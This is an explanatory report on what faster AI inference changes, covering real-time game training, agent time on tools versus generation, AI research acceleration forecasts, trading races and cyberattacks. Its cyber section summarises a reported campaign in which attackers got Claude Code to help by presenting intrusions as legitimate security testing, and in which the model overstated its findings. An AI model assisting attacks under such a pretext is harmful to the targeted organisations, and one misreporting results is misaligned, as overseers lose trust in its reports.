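None of the models above had been trained to play under a live clock. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to do so in Snake and in Frogger, a road-crossing game. They made three changes to ordinary training. The model practised in games that kept running while it reasoned. It received each new game state during that reasoning, instead of only after it had acted. The clock started slow, at 1,600 tokens per step, and gradually sped up.

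The next table shows the scores in Snake as these changes were added one by one. A score of 1 means the model fully completed the task.

| Training | Familiar tasks: 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 | New task: 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused games only | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + live games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
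| + gradually faster clock | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practising in live games made the biggest difference. Seeing new states sooner helped mainly at 200 tokens per step, presumably because the model can do little with them at 50. Gradually speeding up the clock helped most on the familiar tasks at high pressure and very little on the new task at 50 tokens.

Schneider and colleagues also looked at how the models lost on a new Frogger task. At 50 tokens per step, the model trained on paused games lost every time because a car hit it before it finished reasoning. A model trained with a strict cap on its reasoning always moved in time, but lost 76% of its games by making a bad move. The model with the full training won 69% of its games, lost 19% by being too slow, and lost 12% by making a bad move.

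On that task, training helped more than an eightfold speed-up. The model trained on paused games won only 49% of the time even at 400 tokens per step. Generating 50 tokens in 0.3 seconds takes 167 tokens per second, which several commercial services already exceed. The games are simpler than Wen and colleagues' and the model is different, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 13,000 tokens per second above, but it shows how much the required speed depends on what a model has learned to do with few tokens.

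A low score in real time is therefore weak evidence that only faster inference could raise it. But speed and the other remedies also work together. AgileThinker's score rose from 0.58 to 0.88 when it was allowed 16,000 tokens per step instead of 4,000, and the fully trained model won 95% of its Frogger games at 400 tokens.

### How far do the results carry over to the physical world?

Three simplifications limit how well results from most of these games apply to robots or cars. The models in the text games get an accurate description of everything that matters, while a robot has to work out that information from camera images, which takes time and causes mistakes. Aggarwal and Welleck's games do use images, and the effect of the clock was just as large there, so the text format is unlikely to be the cause. A robot also needs time to move, which a token clock leaves out. Finally, the designer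 chooses what happens while the model is thinking. A snake that keeps going soon hits a wall, but a delivery robot can usually stop and wait.

Experiments with real robots suggest that the task matters more than any of these. In *VLASH* (2025), a robot that computed while moving, as in real-time chunking, returned 55% of ping-pong balls, but it largely failed when it stopped to compute. *SmolVLA* (2025) made the same comparison with a robot that puts cubes in a box. The cubes, like the shirts that Black and colleagues' robot folded, don't move while the robot computes. The robot moved 19 cubes in the time allowed when it computed while moving, and nine when it stopped to compute, but its success rate on the tasks was about the same either way.

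Snake and Frogger are much more like ping-pong than like moving cubes. They are good evidence that the same model can go from failing to succeeding when it has more time per step, and that a single doubling of that time can be enough, but finding the speed at which this would happen in a particular physical task requires tests of that task. The remedies may not carry over to physical tasks as easily either, because TORSI's teacher has to replay a situation many times and Schneider and colleagues' training has to start with a slow clock. A robot could practise both ways in a simulator, but traffic on a real road can't be slowed down for training.

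## How much does faster inference speed up work with tools, and research?

In the games, the environment kept changing while the model was thinking. When an agent writes software or does research, the model often has to wait for its environment to finish a test or load a web page, and a higher output speed doesn't shorten those waits.

### Where an agent's time goes

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The work goes roughly like this:

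1. The model processes the request and the conversation so far.
2. It generates some reasoning and a command, for example to search the project's files.
3. The harness checks whether the agent may run the command, sometimes by asking the programmer, and starts it.
4. The command runs, and the harness adds the result to the model's context.
5. The model reads the result and generates the next command, and so on until it writes a final reply.
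6. The programmer reads the reply and decides what to ask next.

Faster output shortens only the time the model spends writing. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured how long the model and its tools took in about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the programming agents Claude Code and Codex for everyday work. An average request took 4.3 minutes and nearly nine calls to the model. Tools took 60% of that time and the model 41%, presumably with a little overlap.

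Requests vary widely around these averages. Half of all requests spent 0.3 seconds or less on tools, while the 4% of tool calls that lasted more than a minute took up 85% of all tool time. A faster model would therefore finish most short requests much sooner, but would speed up the long ones far less.

Faster inference would also shorten some of the tool time, because a tool can be another copy of the model. In the tests in *AgentCgroup* (2026), such sub-agents took 17% of the tool time of an agent running on Haiku, a small Anthropic model. But faster output would not shorten the wait for the first token, which Zhu and colleagues estimate at 3.1 seconds per call in Codex. A typical call then generates 184 tokens at 61 tokens per second, which takes another 3 seconds. Fourteen times the output speed would cut this generation time to 0.2 seconds, but the whole call would only drop from 6.1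 seconds to 3.3.

In these sessions, developers took up more time than the model and the tools combined. The time between requests, when the developer was reading, thinking or away, made up 92% of the total. If each pause is capped at one hour, that share is still 64%, and generation accounts for 14.5%.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a job:

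overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Here *f* is the share of the original time that the part took, and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. However large *s* gets, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*). If generation accounts for half of the original time, even an infinitely fast model can only double the overall speed.

The software developer Alderson illustrates this with his own rough numbers. At 50 tokens per second, one turn of an agent takes 65 seconds, made up of 40 seconds of generation, 15 of tool calls and 10 of human review. At 250 tokens per second, generation takes 8 seconds and the turn takes 33, so a model five times as fast finishes the turn in about half the time.

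The formula also works backwards. The professional tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times as fast on Ultrafast, in the Cerebras test that Er reports, came from a set called GDP-Val. The model worked on them in Codex at medium reasoning effort. If Ultrafast's full 14-fold increase in output speed applied, then

1/5.6 = (1 − *f*) + *f*/14, so *f* ≈ 0.88.

Generation took about 88% of the original time, so no increase in output speed could make these tasks more than about 8.7 times as fast. Doubling Ultrafast's output speed would only raise the overall speedup from 5.6-fold to 6.8-fold. The real increase in output speed may have been less than 14-fold, which would make the ceiling higher. If it was tenfold, for example, generation took 91% of the original time and the ceiling is about 11-fold.

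Cerebras ran this test on its own product, and other researchers have mostly found that agents spend much more of their time on tools. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tools took 13% to 48% of the time, depending on the tasks and the harness, and the harness took up to 9%. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared programming agents with agents that answer questions by searching local documents, and *TomasuLLM* (2026) used two well-known sets of programming tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), where agents had a time limit in real minutes, every model spent more than half its time on tools.

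The last two columns of this table apply Amdahl's law to these measurements, treating all the remaining time as generation:

| Source and type of work | Time on tools and start-up | Gain from 14× output speed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Er, GDP-Val (inferred from the result) | 12% | 5.6× | 8.7× |
| *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, several task sets | 13–48% | 1.9–5.2× | 2.1–7.7× |
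| *TomasuLLM*, SWE-bench Verified | 35% | 2.5× | 2.9× |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, programming | 39% | 2.3× | 2.6× |
| *TomasuLLM*, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40% | 2.3× | 2.5× |
| *AgentCgroup*, programming | 55–60% | 1.6–1.7× | 1.7–1.8× |
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, timed tasks | 54–73% | 1.3–1.7× | 1.4–1.9× |
| Zhu and colleagues, everyday programming | 60% | 1.6× | 1.7× |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, document search | 62% | 1.5× | 1.6× |

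Cerebras's result is therefore at the favourable end, though it isn't implausible. GDP-Val consists of knowledge work, which probably involves less waiting for programs than software engineering does. The share of time spent generating tokens also depends on the model's original speed. One model in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Qwen-35B, generated 127 tokens per second and spent 30% of its time generating. At 54 tokens per second, the Standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, generation would have taken about half of the total time, and the maximum speedup from faster generation would have been about 2 times instead of 1.4.

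Engineers can also reduce the time an agent spends waiting for tools. *TomasuLLM* predicts which tool calls the model will make next and runs them in advance, much as speculative decoding does with tokens. This made agents about 1.3 times as fast on three sets of tasks. *Executing as You Generate* (2026) starts running a program while the model is still writing it.

Running tools during generation saves less time when generation is short. In Alderson's example, all 15 seconds of tool work could in principle run during the 40 seconds of generation. At 14 times the speed, generation takes less than 3 seconds, so at least 12 seconds of tool work would remain after it ends.

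### When does a shorter loop change the work?

The effect of a speed-up also depends on people's schedules. A researcher who starts a batch of experiments in the evening and reads the results in the morning gets one round per day, whether the batch takes four hours or fourteen. If it takes two hours, she can run three or four rounds during the day, using each round's results to design the next.

OpenAI says its researchers commonly launch experiments overnight, and it sees Ultrafast turning this into several rounds during the workday. It gives no measurements, and the wording suggests an expectation more than a result. Generating output 14 times faster would cut a ten-hour batch to two hours only if generation took at least 86% of the time. This is possible if the experiments consist of searching documents, querying data or testing a model on written questions. If they train new models, most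 of the night is spent on training, which Ultrafast doesn't speed up. If generation took 41% of the time, the share Zhu and colleagues measured, ten hours would become about six, and the researcher would probably still get one round per day.

In another Cerebras test, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in just over 11 hours, while Claude Fable 5 took more than 78. This result is less impressive than it looks. The test compared two different models, and because the questions are independent, many slow copies could have answered them at the same time.

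A much shorter wait can also keep a person's attention on the task. An OpenAI researcher whom Er quotes says that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before he can turn to something else. Alderson, who doesn't work for either company, says he now chooses models for everyday work by speed, because several are good enough. He increasingly finds anything below 50 tokens per second slow, but sees little use for much more than 200 in ordinary work.

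This is testimony from a few enthusiastic users, and the researcher among them works for the seller. A better test would randomly assign research teams to Ultrafast or Standard, then compare how many rounds of experiments they complete and what they discover. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, so their feeling more productive isn't enough evidence.

### Does research wait for thinkers or for experiments?

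In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against "thinkism", his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He argued that science also needs experiments, which can go only as fast as the processes they study. Suppose a medical study takes six months of planning and analysis and two years of following patients. If the researchers think ten times as fast, the study takes 24.6 months instead of 30.

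Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI systems that work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and lists the pace of the physical world, missing data and human institutions among the things that would hold them back. He still expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, partly because clever researchers find ways around slow experiments, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals. That part of the gain would come from better ideas, though faster thinking might help find them sooner.

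Pure mathematics is close to the opposite extreme, because it needs few experiments or none. AI research falls in between. Its experiments run on computers, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow, but they need many scarce chips and can take days or weeks.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how much AI could speed up AI research. It is part of *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario of rapid AI progress, and Kokotajlo and Lifland have since replaced it with a revised model. The forecast starts from a "superhuman coder", a system that a company can run in 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy completing programming tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the system need not "think" 30 times as fast to do this, so the definition doesn't specify an output speed.

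They estimate that speed, numbers and skill together would make programming about 100 times as fast. But they expect overall progress in AI software to be only about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss results and choose what to try next. For later systems, which would also be better than people at choosing experiments, they forecast progress 25, 250 and finally 2,000 times as fast.

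*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such large gains require nearly every activity to speed up. For research to go 250 times as fast, the activities that don't speed up at all must have taken less than 0.4% of the original time. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the limit is 0.05%, or about four hours in a year. The essay lists many activities besides experiments, from cleaning data to safety testing, and doubts that AI can speed up all of them that much.

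In the comments, the essay's author conceded that this argument had mostly rested on a misunderstanding. The later systems in the forecast are better than people at almost everything involved in AI research, so few activities would remain at human speed. That leaves open how long the experiments would take. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that choosing much better experiments could more than double progress even if running them got no faster. This gain would come from better judgement, which a model that only ran faster might not have.

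Amdahl's law can also be too pessimistic, since it assumes that every part of the job has to be done in the same amount as before. In practice, researchers can often do more of the work that has become cheap and less of the work that hasn't, for instance by simulating ten designs and building only one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most that research can speed up if people still have to do some of it:

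maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Here α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, no substitution is possible, and the formula gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, that ceiling is a 10-fold speedup. At σ = 0.5, with the same share of tasks, it is 100-fold. The ceiling applies no matter how fast the AI runs or how many copies there are.

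Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for AI research, so the disagreement rests largely on intuition. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that giving researchers a higher serial speed "has to count for something", even with a fixed amount of computing power. It reports that most of the AI researchers asked said they would work somewhat faster with many AI assistants but no extra computing power. In August 2025, before any of the fast services of 2026, METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, surveyed eight forecasting experts and ten people with strong forecasting records. The median probability they gave to a threefold acceleration of AI progress by 2029 was 20% among the experts and 8% in the other group.

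### A company with one week

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question by imagining slower researchers. They compare three AI companies that can use the same total amount of computing power:

| Company | Working time | Staff | Quality of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | none above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | as at a leading AI company |
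| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people for one calendar year. SlowCorp has to plan, run and understand a year's worth of experiments in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland think SlowCorp would do badly, and that NormalCorp could match its progress in a tenth of a year or less. By the same reasoning, they guess that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Someone who thinks that experiments determine the pace of research should expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp, which is hard to believe.

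One objection to this conclusion is that today's companies have about the right balance between researchers and chips. A large cut to one could then hurt research much more than a large increase would help it, just as a farmer loses most of the harvest with a hundredth of the usual water but gains little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that AI researchers now use more than ten million times as much computing power as in 2012, and that research kept working across this range, so the present balance is probably not special. But the experiments also grew, which weakens this answer. If researchers learn most from experiments close to the size of the largest models, the number of those experiments may have grown very little.

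The guess of 20 reflects more than speed, because AutomatedCorp also has more and better staff. Its 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so the AI researchers would need to be at most about 17 times as fast as a person while working. Even 20 times the progress implies a severe bottleneck. If 50 times the speed gave 50 times the progress, and the extra staff tripled that, the total would be about 150 times the progress, before counting the staff's higher quality.

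### Ten times the speed or ten times the copies?

Ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Many growth models allow for this by assuming that progress rises with the number of researchers raised to a power λ below one. Greenblatt and Lifland use λ = 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 staff and λ = 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000. Under these assumptions, the fivefold increase in staff and the later 50-fold increase would each roughly triple progress.

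Speed has no such penalty, as long as the whole research process speeds up. If everything happens *s* times as fast, each calendar year contains *s* years of research, so

rate of progress ∝ *s* × *L*^λ.

Running AI ten times faster gives ten times the progress, while running ten times as many copies gives 5 times the progress at λ = 0.7 and only twice at λ = 0.3. The gap is widest when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, because copies can't run those experiments in parallel.

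This comparison overstates the benefit of speed, because faster inference speeds up the thinking but not most of the experiments. Suppose that thinking and experiments each take half of a project's time. Thinking ten times as fast then makes the project only 1.8 times as fast. Ten copies, each with its own chips for experiments, would still double the rate of progress at λ = 0.3 and increase it fivefold at λ = 0.7. The copies therefore produce faster progress even with the heavier penalty (λ = 0.3), although they need ten times as many chips for experiments.

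GPT-6 Astra on Ultrafast in the API runs six times as fast as on Standard, but one copy costs as much per hour as 36 Standard copies. By the same formula, those 36 copies make progress 36^λ times as fast as one, which is six times as fast when λ is 0.5. The slow copies make more progress for the same money if λ is higher, and the fast copy does if λ is lower and the work consists entirely of generation.

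In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at the research organization Epoch AI, argues that a constant λ still overstates how useful copies are, because it implies that with enough researchers, progress could be as fast as anyone liked. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

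He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or "parallelization technology", his term for the tools and methods for dividing up work and combining the results. For example, a good simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. At any given time, the available technology limits how many researchers can contribute.

AI research faces this limit in two ways, according to Trammell. Training runs and other experiments are partly serial, so more chips let researchers run more of them at once, but shortening each one takes technical advances such as faster chips. Large numbers of AIs doing research would also have to avoid repeating each other's work. They might coordinate better than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks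 that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Running a model faster avoids the problem of coordinating many copies, but it doesn't add new points of view. For example, a faster Einstein would still have Einstein's doubts about quantum mechanics. Trammell suggests giving growing numbers of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to find out when extra copies stop helping. Experimenters could also vary the agents' output speed to measure directly whether making them ten times faster helps more than running ten times as many.

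### Could the gains feed on themselves?

If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and may speed up research further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds one:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows,
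- how much research effort grows when models become more capable, and
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

They put the first at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

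The available evidence suggests an effect smaller than 15% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect per point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

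Neither this index nor METR's time horizon, another common capability metric, measures how fast a model works. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes on half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a horizon of 16 hours may finish such a task in 20 minutes or in two days. The Standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol should therefore get the same score on both metrics, unless one of them runs out of time on some tasks.

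Cunningham and colleagues' calculations would treat higher speed only as more AI labour, the same as extra copies. They leave out any advantage that fast researchers have over a larger number of slower ones, as well as Trammell's limit on copies. Trammell argues that if methods for working in parallel improve too slowly, automating research may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

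The effect of a shortage of chips for experiments is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. In 2025, two of these researchers, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

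A single increase in speed would raise research effort once. The loop would continue only if models kept helping to make their successors faster. This has begun on a small scale, if OpenAI is right that its internal models helped to optimize GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be especially useful for this optimization, because it is easy to check whether a program runs faster. They also point out that some improvements soon reach a limit. If software already uses 50% of what a chip can do, even perfect optimization can only double its speed, and going further requires different chips or a different model.

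## What does being faster decide in games, markets and cyberattacks?

Faster research would benefit a company even if its rivals' research sped up by the same amount, but in a contest, getting faster helps only if the opponent doesn't speed up as much. A sprinter who gets 2% faster wins no more races if her rivals do too.

How big a lead has to be depends on how consistent the rivals are. Suppose each rival's reaction time varies randomly from round to round, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and one of them is faster by *d* on average. The chance that this one reacts first is

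P = Φ(*d*/(σ√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If two people's reaction times each vary by 30 milliseconds, a lead of 5 milliseconds wins about 55% of rounds. If two computer programs vary by one microsecond (a millionth of a second), a lead of 5 microseconds wins more than 99.9% of rounds, although it is a thousand times smaller.

When the winner takes the whole prize, rivals may pay for speed that cancels out. Suppose two equally fast firms compete for £100, and either can buy an upgrade for £30 that makes it slightly faster. One firm's average profit is:

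| | Rival stays slow | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays slow | £50 | £0 |
| Firm upgrades | £70 | £20 |

The upgrade leaves the firm £20 better off whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it. Each still wins half the time but is £30 poorer.

### Language models that fight and trade

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, tested language models in two contests of this kind. In Street Fighter, a martial-arts video game, each model reads a short description of the fight and chooses its character's next moves while the opponent keeps fighting. The other test, HFTBench, simulates high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second:

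1. Every second, all the models receive the same information, based on real prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares on 5 August 2024.
2. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, the models start working out what to do.
3. The simulated exchange ranks them by response time and gives faster ones a better price.
4. The score is the model's return for the day on $10,000.

All the models came from the open Qwen2.5 family and had 1.5 to 14 billion weights. To vary a model's speed, Kang and colleagues lowered the numerical precision of some layers from 8 bits to 4, starting with the layers this degraded least. The table shows results for the 14-billion-weight model in the trading test and for the 3-billion-weight model in fights against its own 16-bit version, which took 349 milliseconds to respond.

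| Layers at 4 bits | Trading: response time | Return for the day | Street Fighter: response time | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | not listed | not listed | 200 ms | 80% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 503 ms | 0% | 153 ms | 0% |

In both tests, a little rounding appears to help because the model responds sooner, but more rounding ruins its decisions. In Street Fighter, a model gains nothing by responding in less than about 200 milliseconds, because an action takes that long to play out.

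The method changes the model as well as its speed, so most rows of the table can't show the effect of speed alone. The best evidence is the first row for Street Fighter, because going from 16 bits to 8 usually reduces quality very little. The change cut response time by 36%, and the faster version won 29 of 40 matches, which would happen less than 1% of the time between equal players. Kang and colleagues report that a 20% cut was enough to beat slower opponents consistently. The further rise in win rate from 72.5% to 80% is only three matches and could easily be luck.

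The trading results are weaker evidence that speed helps, because the pricing rule guarantees a faster model a better price for the same decision. They are more informative about the importance of good decisions. The 7-billion-weight model lost money at every speed, and lost more at 394 milliseconds (12.9%) than at 619 (3.3%). Kang and colleagues suggest that a model with poor judgement may lose money faster when it runs faster. But the fastest version, at 386 milliseconds, lost only 7.3%, so two stocks on one day may be too little data to establish a pattern. A return of 26.5% in a day also suggests the simulated market is far easier to profit from than a real one.

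### AlphaStar's fast hands

An earlier game-playing system shows how easily people can mistake speed for strategy. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players, known as TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each at StarCraft II. Players in this game build a base, raise an army and fight in real time, giving orders to dozens of units. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act. According to Oriol Vinyals, one of its developers, the software ignored any actions above these rates:

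| Period | Highest rate per minute | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The limits look fair, since professionals make more than 300 actions per minute, according to Scientific American. AlphaStar was even slower than MaNa on average. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, counted 180 actions per minute for AlphaStar and 270 for MaNa in their second game. Their peak rates over five seconds were 495 and 615 actions per minute, respectively.

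The averages don't show when each player was fastest. MaNa peaked early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either any new orders. AlphaStar peaked while giving precise orders to many units in the battle that probably decided the game. Korzekwa looked at other professional games and found that people usually peak at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, with no clear case above 450. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. Over five seconds, that is about 42 useful orders, compared with about 25 for a fast human.

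Korzekwa found no filler clicks in the combat peaks he examined, so AlphaStar's clicks there were not pointless. A popular explanation was that AlphaStar had learned pointless clicking from recordings of human games, so DeepMind had to set a high limit on its actions, and AlphaStar then used the spare actions to fight. *Did AlphaStar just click faster* objects that the same clicks can't be both pointless and decisive.

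Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, probably won through speed, though he thinks this is hard to prove. AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, while a person sees one screen at a time. A version that had to move its view like a person lost its only game against the professional player MaNa, but it had also received half as much training. Speed was not enough by itself, since skilled players had been beating simple programs with superhuman speed for years. DeepMind tightened the limits on AlphaStar's speed before it played on the public European servers in 2019, and it still reached the game's top league.

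A limit on average speed therefore doesn't rule out a large advantage at decisive moments. Someone using a language model to compete could similarly run it at Standard speed most of the time and pay for Ultrafast only when a quick decision might settle the contest.

### Races won by ten microseconds

Financial markets provide much better data than games on what a small lead is worth. Suppose a trading firm in London offers to sell shares at £10.00 each. The price of a closely related asset then jumps, and everyone watching can tell that the shares are now worth £10.02. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while its rivals send messages to buy. The exchange processes messages in order of arrival, so the firm loses 2p on each share it sells if a rival's message arrives first.

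Economists call this latency arbitrage. It rewards speed even if nobody has private information. Even if everyone learns the news at the same instant and has the same equipment, one message still has to come first.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines one such opportunity, which arises when the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index in Chicago gets out of line with the price of a New York fund that tracks the same index. As traders became faster, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Traders also spent heavily to keep up. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes a private project, completed in 2010, that cost $300 million and laid a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, shortening the round trip by about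 three milliseconds.

Researchers had struggled to measure these races across a whole market because public records show only the messages that succeed. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used every message to and from the London Stock Exchange concerning 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts. It counted a race when several traders tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

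The study found an average of 537 races per day for each of the 100 largest companies, about one per minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Six firms won 82% of the races. In about 4% of races, the margin was so small that the winner's message had arrived slightly after the loser's, but random delays inside the exchange's computers put it first.

An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading in these shares. Profits from races equaled 0.53 hundredths of a percent of the value of all trades outside races. Investors' average trading cost, measured as the gap between the price paid and the middle of the market, was just over 3 hundredths of a percent. Dividing the profit figure by this cost, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating races would reduce the cost by 17%. They also estimate that races are worth about $5 billion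 a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, though this is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange.

Budish and colleagues propose to remove the prize by changing how exchanges work. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then processes them all together at a single price. This has two effects:

- A lead of 5 microseconds matters only if the news arrives in the last 5 microseconds before an auction. With ten auctions per second, that applies to one piece of news in 20,000.
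- If several traders want the outdated £10.00 offer, they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards £10.02. Most of the gain then goes to the seller instead of the fastest buyer.

In a letter to an American regulator, Budish and colleagues add that batching would remove the incentive to make trading software faster at the expense of reliability. They also expect it to make small, sudden market crashes less likely.

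High-speed trading has benefits too. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) cites evidence that fast traders help prices reflect new information sooner, and a theory that they make it easier for buyers and sellers who arrive at different times to trade. Aquilina and colleagues agree that replacing human traders with computers made trading cheaper overall, but most of that gain came before the mid-2000s. Investors may well have benefited from the switch from minutes to milliseconds, even if the later race to microseconds was mostly waste.

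Faster language models won't win these races, because even at 750 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol takes 1.3 milliseconds to generate one token, more than 130 times the usual winning margin. But faster models could matter when traders have to interpret text, such as a company's results or a central bank's statement. If interpreting a statement takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the model finishes in 37 seconds at Standard speed and 2.7 seconds at Ultrafast. A trader with Ultrafast could then act about half a minute before a rival using the same model at Standard speed.

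OpenAI advertises Ultrafast as "turning speed into a competitive advantage" and lists analyzing market signals among its uses. A customer keeps that advantage over a rival only until the rival can buy the service too. The trading firm Jane Street is an early customer, but its published comment is about helping programmers concentrate, not about trading.

### An attack at several requests per second

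Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks the company detected in September 2025 by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. It got the model to help by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

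At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day. No human team could match even the lower rate, but many copies of Claude were attacking several targets at once, so no single copy needed to be unusually fast. Five requests per second spread evenly across ten targets, for example, would be one request to each target every two seconds. The attack is therefore evidence of what many copies working autonomously can do, rather than of what faster inference adds. The group carried it out months before the fast services of 2026 existed.

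Anthropic's examples also allow a rough estimate of how much time a faster model would have saved. In one phase, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed its findings for two to ten minutes. If the AI had spent all four hours generating output, a model 14 times as fast would have needed about 17 minutes, and a ten-minute review would have taken more than a third of the total time. The real gain would have been smaller, because the agents also had to wait for tools and for the targets' computers. The reviewers couldn't safely skip the review either, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

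### How much time do defenders have?

Security firms publish annual figures from the intrusions they investigate. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer to another in the same network. M-Trends 2026, the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant, provides further figures, some of which appear in SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) and Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026).

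| Interval | Earlier | In 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to spread, average | about 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| First access to spread, fastest case | not listed | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| First access to handover to a second criminal group, median | over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | SecurityWeek |
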